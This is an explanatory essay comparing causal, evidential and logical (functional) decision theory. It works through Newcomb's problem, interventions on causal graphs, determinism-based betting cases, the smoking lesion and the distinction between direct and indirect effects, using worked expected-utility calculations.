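# What counts as an effect of an action: causal, evidential and logical accounts, and the split between direct and indirect effects

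## What are the three ways to say what an action brings about?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between acts when she is unsure what will come of them. Under all the main theories, she should judge an act by its consequences, but the theories differ on which facts count as consequences. The causal account counts whatever the act causes. The evidential account counts whatever becomes more or less probable once one learns that the agent has acted that way. The logical account counts whatever depends on the result of the agent's reasoning, including other people's predictions of that result. A separate dispute, mostly among statisticians and philosophers of causation, is whether an effect in the ordinary causal sense really divides into a direct and an indirect part, or whether the division comes from how a researcher has drawn the model.

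All three accounts use one formula. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) measures how much the agent values o, and P(o if a) is the probability of o if she does a. She should choose the act with the highest total.

The probability of each outcome has to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a similar student values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She has a 90% chance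 of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study, even though she would be better off having fun whether she passed or failed.

Nobody disputes that case. The trouble is the word "if" in P(o if a), which the formula leaves undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the rival theories as competing ways to fill that slot:

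- Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills it with P(o | a), the probability of the outcome conditional on the act.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) fills it with P(o | do(a)), the probability of the outcome when something sets the act from outside.
- Functional decision theory (FDT), their own version of the logical account, fills it with the probability of the outcome on the supposition that the agent's decision procedure yields a.

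The values U(o) are the same in all three.

### A barometer and a storm

The difference between P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) is easiest to see when nobody is choosing anything. When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from Richard Jeffrey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure drops on 20 of 100 days. The mercury falls on exactly those 20 days, and a storm comes on 16 of them and on 4 of the other 80.

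The **conditional probability** of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. The mercury falls on 20 days in 100, and there is a storm on 16 of those days, so P(storm | mercury falls) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. When the mercury stays up, the probability of a storm is only 4 / 80 = 0.05. A sailor can therefore learn a lot about the weather from a barometer. But the falling mercury doesn't cause the storm, and the sailor couldn't tell this from the percentages alone.

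A **causal graph** supplies the missing information. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y by a route that passes through no other variable in the diagram. The barometer's graph has one arrow from pressure to mercury and another from pressure to storm. No arrow joins the mercury and the storm, which go together because they share a cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an **intervention** on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, an intervention erases the arrows that point into the variable. The usual notation is do(X = x). If someone pushes the mercury down by hand on days picked by a coin toss, storms will follow on about 20% of those days, which is their usual rate. So P(storm | do(mercury low)) = 0.2,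 whereas the conditional probability P(storm | mercury low) is 0.8. The coin toss matters because it makes the choice of days independent of the air pressure. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the experimenter looks at the air pressure first and freely chooses to set the dial to match it. The dial then still matches the weather, although it doesn't affect it.

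A **counterfactual** is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, often on one particular occasion. Yesterday the mercury fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the mercury had stayed up? Someone who imagines an intervention keeps yesterday's pressure, changes only the mercury, and answers yes. Someone else might reason that the mercury would have stayed up only if the pressure had been high, in which case there would probably have been no storm. Philosophers call this "backtracking", and the arrow-erasing procedure rules it out.

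None of this yet counts against the evidential account. An agent who pushes the mercury down herself knows why it is down, so her push is no sign of a storm, and the probability of a storm conditional on her push is also 20%. The theories give different probabilities only when the agent's own act is, like the unforced reading, a symptom of a hidden condition that also affects whether she gets what she wants.

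### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published such a case in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. Nothing she does now will change what the boxes hold. Yudkowsky and Soares, like many others, suppose that the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

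| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the agent care only about money, and let each dollar count the same. An evidential decision theorist weights the outcomes by their probability conditional on each act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

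So she takes one box, which has a much higher expected value. She would do the same with a far less accurate predictor. If the accuracy is r, one box is worth $1,000,000 × r and both are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so one box is worth more whenever r exceeds 50.05%. The accuracy must hold for each choice separately, though. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, but anyone who takes one box gets nothing.

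A causal decision theorist, by contrast, uses the same probability, p, for the million whichever act she is weighing, because the contents are already settled.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability p she gives to the million being there. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" because it pays more in each column of the table.

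*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could estimate each theorist's probabilities from data, using a method that recalls the barometer example. The evidential probabilities come from observing many similar people who face the boxes and recording what they choose and win. One-boxers will win about $990,000 on average, and two-boxers about $11,000. The causal probabilities come from assigning the choice at random, in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. The million then turns up equally often in both groups, and the people who had to take both boxes end up $1,000 richer on average.

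The logical account also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. If she supposes that her reasoning ends in "one box", she must also suppose that the forecast matches. She takes only the opaque box because it then has a 99% chance of being full, whereas if she took both boxes it would have a 99% chance of being empty.

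Those who favour taking one box usually point to the winnings. One-boxers nearly always leave as millionaires and two-boxers nearly never do, and the agent wants only money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a case for taking both boxes that imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. Whether the box is empty or holds the million, the friend will signal "take both". The agent knows this without receiving the signal, and so might as well follow the advice. Two-boxers reply to the point about winnings that the millionaires were lucky to be offered a full box, and that they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

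These arguments mostly don't answer each other, because the first compares people who met different boxes and the second compares two acts in front of the same boxes. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. The dispute is over which one measures the quality of a choice, so neither side can appeal to its own comparison without assuming its conclusion.

Nozick observed, in a remark quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, that almost everyone finds the answer to the problem obvious and that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Half a century later, professional philosophers are still fairly evenly split. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. According to the official figures in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered this question accepted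 or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers.) Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks down the same survey by field and shows 73% of decision theorists favoring two boxes and 21% favoring one. That group has only 48 people, though, and people drawn to causal reasoning may be more likely to study decision theory. The one-box share is also a poor measure of support for EDT, since a follower of FDT gives the same answer for a different reason.

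### Direct and indirect effects

The dispute about direct and indirect effects begins with ordinary causation, in cases without predictors. Roughly, an act has an indirect effect on an outcome when it changes a mediator, which then changes the outcome. Its direct effect is whatever it does to the outcome without going through that mediator. For example, a drug might lower the risk of a stroke indirectly, by lowering blood pressure. It might also lower the risk by acting on the blood itself, which would be a direct effect relative to blood pressure.

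An action's direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy each hold a rock. Billy lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she does not. She throws, and the window breaks. Her throw directly breaks the window, but it also indirectly protects the window by keeping Billy from throwing his rock. These effects cancel, because Billy would have broken the window if she had not. Her throw therefore makes no overall difference to whether the window breaks, yet most people would say without hesitation that she broke it. To support that judgement, one has to assume that Billy would not throw either way and ask what difference her throw makes then.

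It is less clear how far we can rely on the distinction between direct and indirect effects, because an arrow on a causal graph is direct only relative to the variables someone chose to include. The graph for the barometer example has an arrow straight from pressure to storm. If we add wind as a variable between them, some or all of that direct effect becomes indirect, though the weather itself has not changed.

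Newcomb's problem involves both disputes. On a causal decision theorist's graph, an arrow runs from the agent's choice to her winnings, which accounts for the extra $1,000. The million depends on the forecast, which depends on what sort of chooser she was beforehand. Her present choice is not on that path, so the million is neither a direct nor an indirect effect of taking one box. MacDermott and colleagues draw the graph for FDT with the agent's decision rule as a separate variable. Changing that rule alters the winnings through both the act and the forecast, so the million counts as an indirect effect, mediated by the forecast. An evidential decision theorist can calculate her expected winnings without choosing between these graphs, because the probability of the million given that she takes one box is 99% on either.

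## How does a causal graph fix an action's consequences?

The founders of causal decision theory formulated it with counterfactuals, before the do-operator existed. Causal graphs later gave another way to calculate much the same probabilities. Under all the standard versions of the theory, an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. These versions face problems when the agent believes that the past and the laws of nature already determine what she will do.

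### Probabilities of counterfactuals

The best-known version comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They start from the thought that anyone weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if she did it. So they weight each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual:

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The expression a □→ o means "if she did a, o would result". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula to David Lewis in a 1972 letter, and Gibbard and Harper developed and published it.

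To use the formula, the agent needs to know when such a counterfactual is true. On the standard account, it is true if o comes about in the possible worlds most like ours in which she does a. On Lewis's measure of likeness, as Kment summarises it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, these worlds share our history until the act or shortly before it, and then diverge. If our world is deterministic, meaning that its laws and its state at any one time settle everything else that happens, the divergence requires a small breach of our laws, which philosophers call a small miracle.

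Newcomb's predictor has already acted, so the opaque box has the same contents in the closest world where the agent takes one box and the closest world where she takes both. Two-boxing again yields $1,000 more than one-boxing.

This version has difficulty with chance. If nobody tosses a coin, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" may both be untrue. The probabilities in the sum then need not add up to one.

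### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own version, published in 1981, does without probabilities of counterfactuals. He divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each of which spells out completely how her present acts would and would not affect the things she cares about. The formula is

U(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a & K)

where K runs over the hypotheses. P(K) is an unconditional probability. She doesn't ask how likely K is given her act, because K already lists what each act would lead to and she has no influence over which list is the true one. Newcomb's problem has two such lists, which are the two columns of its payoff table.

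The formula gives causal answers only if the agent starts from the right hypotheses. Suppose she sorts the possibilities by whether the forecast is right (99%) or wrong (1%):

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These are the evidential decision theorist's figures, although they came from Lewis's formula. The mistake was to treat "the forecast is right" as a dependency hypothesis. The forecast is in the past, but whether it is right depends on what she does now. To avoid this problem, Lewis allowed only dependency hypotheses as states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the whole dispute in these terms. Both camps can weight states by their unconditional probabilities, but evidential theorists require the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require them to be causally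 independent.

Causal decision theory counts the difference an act would make, which is slightly different from the usual slogan that it counts whatever the act causes. In one of Kment's examples, an agent and Mary each have a button. If either of them presses today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow, and any later press will do nothing. The agent is certain that Mary will press hers shortly after 8 p.m. If the agent presses first, she causes the improvement. But the world will improve anyway, and she doesn't care who brings it about, so she has no reason to press. Suzy's throw at the window has the same structure.

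Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, concludes from such cases that a theory built on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory proper and is better. J. Dimitri Gallow replies that the theory doesn't need a new name. Either way, the formulas of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis give the right answer about the button.

### Cutting the arrow into the act

Lewis's formula leaves the agent to find the dependency hypotheses for herself, and a causal graph gives her a method. Call the direct causes of a variable in the graph its "parents". Assume that once we know the values of a variable's parents, nothing else in the graph tells us more about it, except the variables that it influences in turn. Then the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

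P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. An intervention that sets Xⱼ to x deletes one factor:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over all i except j, if xⱼ = x, and 0 otherwise

This is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's **truncated factorisation**. The missing factor carried the influence of Xⱼ's usual causes, so deleting it is the algebraic equivalent of erasing the arrows into Xⱼ. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett writes the same rule as the original probability divided by the probability of Xⱼ's value given everything in the graph that Xⱼ doesn't influence.

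In Newcomb's problem, the act and the forecast go together although neither causes the other. Barnett requires a graph to include a common cause in such cases. In the version of the story that Barnett uses, the predictor is a psychologist who may, for instance, know of a gene that fixes the agent's choice. Call the common cause her disposition. Arrows run from the disposition to the act and to the forecast, and from the act and the forecast to the winnings. The product is

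P(disposition) × P(act | disposition) × P(forecast | disposition) × P(winnings | act, forecast)

Let us invent some numbers. Half of all people have a one-boxing disposition and half a two-boxing one, the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and people act in line with their disposition 99% of the time. Setting the act to "one box" deletes P(act | disposition) and changes the probabilities as follows:

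| Disposition and forecast | Act | Probability before | Probability after do(one box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| One box | Both boxes | 0.005 | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 0.495 | 0 |

Before the intervention, the probability of a one-box forecast given that she takes one box is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99. After an intervention that sets her act to either "one box" or "both boxes", the probability is 0.5, the same as in the whole population. So taking one box has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

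This calculation follows Lewis's formula. The two possible forecasts are the dependency hypotheses, and each keeps its unconditional probability. Barnett reports an argument by Pearl and the philosopher James Joyce that the prominent versions of causal decision theory always agree once the agent has described the causal situation correctly. The agent has to supply that description herself, and if she leaves out an arrow or draws one that isn't there, the truncated product will be wrong.

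### Is a choice an intervention?

The do-operator represents an intervention that overrides the usual causes of an act, but it isn't obvious that a person's decision does this. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), used this doubt to reinterpret the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. On their reading, both sides can calculate with ordinary conditional probabilities. The causal theorist conditions on an intervention that produces the act, because she believes that a deliberate choice breaks the link between the act and its usual causes. The evidential theorist believes that the link remains. They then disagree about how choices come about, but can share the same principle of rational choice.

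Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention is a factual question, and she could be unsure of the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some human actions qualify as interventions because they have the right causal features, not merely because they are free or human. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem gives probability q to her choice being an intervention. If it is, the forecast will match her choice only half the time. Otherwise it will match 99% of the time. If she thinks each choice is equally likely whether or not it is an intervention, the forecast's overall accuracy is 0.5q + 0.99(1 − q). She should take one box as long as this exceeds the break-even accuracy of 50.05%, which it does unless q is above about 99.9%. Someone who reasons this way and still takes both boxes must therefore be almost certain that her choice is an intervention.

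Many two-boxers are not certain of that, and would take both boxes even if they were convinced that a gene was producing their choice. Barnett, following Joyce, treats an intervention as a way of supposing an act that doesn't require any belief about what actually causes it. A causal theorist can then cut the arrow into her act in her calculation while believing that the causal link exists in the world. (Barnett later applies the operation to the agent's policy instead of her act.) So Meek and Glymour's reading fits people who see a choice as the start of a new causal chain, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with those who recommend taking both boxes whatever causes the choice.

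### Betting on the past

Cutting an arrow in a calculation seems harmless as long as the resulting combination could occur, as in the table above, where a few people with a two-boxing disposition take one box. Arif Ahmed, the best-known recent defender of evidential decision theory, devised a case called "Betting on the Past" in which the combination can't occur. It opens the chapter on determinism in his *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

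In Kment's version, an agent must either raise her arm or leave it down. Each option is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together make it inevitable that she will leave her arm down. She is certain that determinism is true and that she can't influence the past or the laws.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
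| Leave arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

A causal decision theorist gives P the same probability, p, under both options:

- Raise arm: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Leave arm down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her arm is worth $9 more, whatever the value of p. As in Newcomb's problem, one option pays more in each column. But if she raises her arm, P must have been false and she loses $1, whereas if she leaves it down, P must have been true and she wins $1. The causal theorist has chosen a bet she is sure to lose over one she is sure to win. An evidential decision theorist compares −$1 with $1 and leaves her arm down.

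On a graph, the facts behind P would be a cause of the act. Setting the act to "raise" cuts that arrow and leaves the probability of P at p. The calculation therefore gives weight p to the cell with the $10 prize, but she can't end up in that cell, because in it her arm goes up although the past and the laws make it stay down. *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the source of the problem. The distant past and the laws are outside her control, but under determinism they together entail what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and imagine choosing differently.

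Schwarz does not share Ahmed's verdict on the bet, though. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he points out that P implies that she will lower her hand. She controls whether she does that, so he finds it unclear that P's truth is outside her causal control. Kment holds that a proposition solely about the past and the laws is beyond her influence, even when it is logically equivalent to a proposition about tomorrow. His view applies to P only if P is solely about the past and the laws, which a reader who sides with Schwarz will doubt.

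### Keeping the laws or keeping the past

According to McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that, under determinism, if an agent had chosen differently, either the laws would have failed somewhere or the distant past would have been different. Lewis's small miracles are failures of the laws that keep the past as it was, and so they lead to the losing bet on P.

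Small miracles also fail in a second case of Ahmed's, "Betting on the Laws". Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who is nearly certain that a deterministic theory L is true. She must endorse or deny L in a paper, and she cares only about being right. There are two ways in which she could be right if she endorsed it:

- She does endorse L, and L is true. In the closest world where she denies it instead, a small miracle has occurred, so L is false there and her denial would be right too.
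- She actually denies L, but in the closest world where she endorses it, L is true. That world shares our past, and from that past L would lead to her endorsing it. Since she doesn't, L must be false in our world, and her denial is right.

So whenever she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. This means that denying L has at least as high an expected utility as endorsing it, no matter how strong her evidence for L is. Hardly anyone thinks it is good advice to deny L even when the evidence for it is strong.

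The obvious alternative is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman have defended counterfactuals on which, if an agent had acted otherwise, the universe would always have been slightly different, perhaps only in the arrangement of some atoms. The agent who considers raising her arm must then suppose a past that makes P false, so she leaves her arm down. With the laws fixed, the scientist endorses L. But Williamson and Sandgren reply with "Betting on History", in which the scientist must endorse or deny the claim that the universe was once in a particular state H. She is nearly certain that it was. Because the theory lets the past vary, a parallel argument shows that she would do no worse by denying H, so someone can offer a bet of this kind whether a theory varies the laws or the past.

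This makes Hedden's treatment of determinism look incomplete. Hedden accepts that either the laws or the past depends counterfactually on the act, although the act can't cause either to be different, and counts this in favor of counterfactuals over causation. But it matters which of the two depends on the act, because a semantics that lets the past vary yields good advice about P and bad advice about H.

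Several philosophers have therefore tried to keep both fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different, though Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, is not convinced. Williamson and Sandgren offer two routes. The agent can consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws determine one act and she does another. Or she can read a bet on L as a bet about the actual world, so that what holds in other worlds doesn't affect whether she wins. On both routes, endorsing L would win if and only if L is true, as they wanted. But both also hold P fixed when she imagines raising her arm, which brings back the losing bet on the past. Williamson and Sandgren accept this and add a second repair.

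### Leaving out what could not happen

The second repair restricts which hypotheses count. Before evaluating an act, the agent discards every hypothesis K under which she knows that the act would break the actual laws. She then rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one:

U(a) = Σ P(K | not Dₐ) × U(a & K)

Dₐ covers the discarded cases. When she considers raising her arm, she discards the case where P is true, which leaves a certain loss of $1. When she considers leaving it down, she discards the case where P is false, which leaves a certain gain of $1. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who sometimes errs, she knows of no combination of act and box contents that would break a law, so she discards nothing and still takes both boxes.

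Kment's repair goes further. He asks the agent to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision doesn't affect, including the laws. This turns out to be a mixture of the two rival theories:

U(a) = w × (evidential value of a if those facts determine her choice) + (1 − w) × (causal value of a if they don't)

The weight w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does a, assuming they are compatible with a. In Betting on the Past, she is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she calculates exactly as an evidential theorist would.

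Both repairs give up a constraint that causal theorists have wanted to keep. As Fusco states it, if the agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, then supposing an act should leave that state's probability unchanged. In Betting on the Past, supposing that she raises her arm lowers the probability of P from p to 0, although raising her arm doesn't cause P to be false. Some such loss may be unavoidable. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that no method of supposing an act can both give the intuitive answer about the laws and recommend taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those same laws.

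Kment accepts this drawback and changes his answer to the original problem because of it. An agent should take one box if she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and both if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the answer depends on her probabilities. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones and the predictor is 99% reliable whether or not determinism is true. The evidential part then favours one box by $979,000, while the causal part favours both by only $1,000, so she should take one box if w exceeds 1 in 980. If she also thinks each choice equally likely, w passes that threshold when she gives determinism a probability of about 0.2%.

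## Can conditional probabilities alone fix an action's consequences?

To apply evidential decision theory, an agent only has to know how probable each outcome is given each act. The theory needs no small miracles or impossible worlds, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened if the past or the laws had been different. Richard Jeffrey developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Critics usually attack it with cases in which an act is a symptom of something bad but doesn't cause it.

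### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey gives probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent will do. Take any partition, meaning a set of states of which exactly one must hold. Then

U(a) = Σ P(S | a) × U(a & S)

where S runs over the states. Since P(S | a) is just P(S & a) / P(a), the agent can calculate everything from her utilities and a **joint probability distribution**, which gives a probability to every combination of acts, states and outcomes. She never has to say what causes what.

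She also gets the same answer from every partition. If she splits a state S by whether it rains, the weights of the two parts add up to P(S | a), and U(a & S) was already the weighted average of their utilities, so the total stays the same. Lewis's formula gave the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem when the agent sorted the possibilities by whether the forecast was right. With Jeffrey's formula, she can sort them that way or by what the opaque box holds, and taking one box is worth $990,000 either way.

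*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions two further attractions of using conditional probabilities alone. First, probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas philosophers have long argued about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Second, on Jeffrey's theory, the expected utility of an act is simply its desirability, or how much the agent would welcome the news that she was going to do it. A causal theorist has to say that it is sometimes rational to choose an act when a more desirable one is available. Causal theorists usually reply that we choose in order to bring about good things, and that good news is worth nothing by itself.

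Using conditional probabilities this way requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts. If she gives an act a probability of zero, P(S | a) is undefined. Very small probabilities can also cause trouble, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with an agent who must choose between $1 and $100. She believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 check-up. Given that she takes the $100, she expects to end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. That would be an odd belief to start with, but Jeffrey's formula allows it.

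### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when people learned that smokers got cancer much more often than others, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. Philosophers turned this into a thought experiment in which a lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless.

Let half the population have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. In a group of 1,000 people, the numbers are:

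| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| No lesion | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 370 | 500 | 130 |

So cancer is 74% likely given smoking and 26% likely given not smoking. But if a coin toss determined whether each person smoked, half of each group would have the lesion, and the cancer rate in both would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

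Suppose an agent enjoys smoking, which adds 1 to her utility, and cancer takes away 10. These are the values in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The evidential calculation is

- Smoke: 0.74 × (−9) + 0.26 × 1 = −6.4
- Abstain: 0.26 × (−10) + 0.74 × 0 = −2.6

and the causal calculation is

- Smoke: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- Abstain: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The evidential theorist abstains, and would abstain whenever smoking went with a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the probability of cancer. She would reason the same way if smoking caused the disease. Most people think she is mistaken, because she is giving up a pleasure to avoid evidence of a lesion she already has or doesn't have.

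### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Jeffrey replied that a realistic agent would have no reason to abstain. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and the agent can feel whether she has that urge before she decides. A rational agent uses all her evidence, so she should condition on the urge as well as on the act. If the lesion affects smoking only through the urge, then once she knows whether she has the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice. The probability of cancer is then the same whether she smokes or not, so she may as well enjoy smoking. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the urge.

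We can add an urge to smoke to the example without changing the table. Suppose 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it feel the urge. Of those who feel it, 87.5% smoke, and of those who don't, 12.5% do. An agent who feels the urge has a 90% chance of having the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. That is higher than the 74% for smokers in general, but it is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth −7.2 and abstaining −8.2, so she smokes.

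The defence works only if the lesion influences smoking entirely through the urge. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve in a way they can't detect, so that among those with the urge, 85% of people with the lesion smoke but only 50% of those without it do. For an agent with the urge, the probability of cancer is now about 85% if she smokes and 68% if she abstains. She again abstains, because the difference of 17 points is more than 10.

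The defence also fails if the agent can't observe her own urges. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* constructs such a case. Each of its agents has one component that holds beliefs and another that evaluates acts using those beliefs and the agent's utilities. The first component has no access to the utilities or the evaluation, so the agent never learns what it wants. This design is strange, but a person with unconscious motives could be in a somewhat similar position.

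Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they think the smoking lesion is an unfair test of it and recommend that philosophers stop using the example. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. So the agent's 74% must come from people who decide in some other way, and she has no good reason to apply it to herself. This seems right, and it means the example can't settle much unless it specifies whose behaviour produced the statistics.

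### Knowing one's own mind

Eells wanted a defence that would cover agents who feel no particular urge. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option. Her knowledge of those beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle", then serves the same purpose as the tickle. But this argument applies to Newcomb's problem too. Whatever the predictor noticed about the agent can affect her choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. EDT then recommends taking both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes the resulting choice for evidentialists, who can either defend taking one box or try to bring causal considerations into their theory.

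Brian Skyrms objected that an agent can't simply help herself to her final beliefs and desires, because she reaches them by deliberating. He modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which she becomes more confident that she will do whichever act currently looks better by Jeffrey's formula. He also assumed, in the spirit of Eells, that the link between her choice and the million weakens as she becomes sure of what she will do. The process then goes as follows:

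1. While she is undecided, the link is strong, so one box looks better and she leans towards it.
2. As she becomes more confident of taking one box, the link weakens, and the million counts for less in the comparison.
3. Just short of certainty, the two options look equally good. If she became any more confident, the extra $1,000 would make both boxes look better and push her back.

So she gets stuck, nearly sure that she will take one box but never certain. She ends up taking both only if she was almost sure at the start that she would.

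Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to make the link's weakening depend on how close the agent is to certainty. If the link instead weakens as deliberation goes on, however certain she is, it eventually becomes too weak to outweigh the $1,000. She then ends up certain that she will take both boxes, from almost any starting point. Huttegger doesn't claim that this fully reconciles the theories, which can still conflict when an agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly.

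The model is coherent, but a one-boxer will dispute its central assumption. If the predictor has been right 99% of the time even about people who thought the problem through and knew their own minds, an agent who has finished deliberating should still treat her choice as strong evidence about what is in the box. Whether the link between her choice and the box's contents weakens as she deliberates depends on how the predictor works, and she can't learn that by introspection alone.

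### Effective strategies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave a more general reason to think that probabilities are not enough. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), she argues that we can't reduce causal laws to laws about which things occur together, and that we need causal laws to tell which strategies work. She begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA wrote that people with its life insurance live longer, on average, than customers of ordinary insurers, but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life.

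A cause should raise the probability of its effect among people who are alike in other relevant ways, but to apply this test we have to know which factors to hold fixed. In the smoking table, 90% of people with the lesion get cancer whether or not they smoke, as do 10% of those without it, so the correlation between smoking and cancer disappears once we hold the lesion fixed. (In other examples the correlation reverses, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.) But if smoking caused cancer by damaging the lungs, comparing only people with equally damaged lungs would hide a real danger. For Cartwright, the people we compare must be alike in the other causes of the outcome, so applying the test already requires causal knowledge.

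Ismael and Price observe in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979* that this argument parallels the usual case for causal decision theory. Huw Price defends the evidential side by arguing that the troublesome correlations are absent from the probabilities an agent uses when she deliberates. An insurer can infer from a stranger's purchase that the stranger is probably a teacher. The buyer can't treat her own purchase that way, because she sees it as her choice, to be made on the reasons she is now weighing. From her point of view, buying the policy doesn't make a long life more probable.

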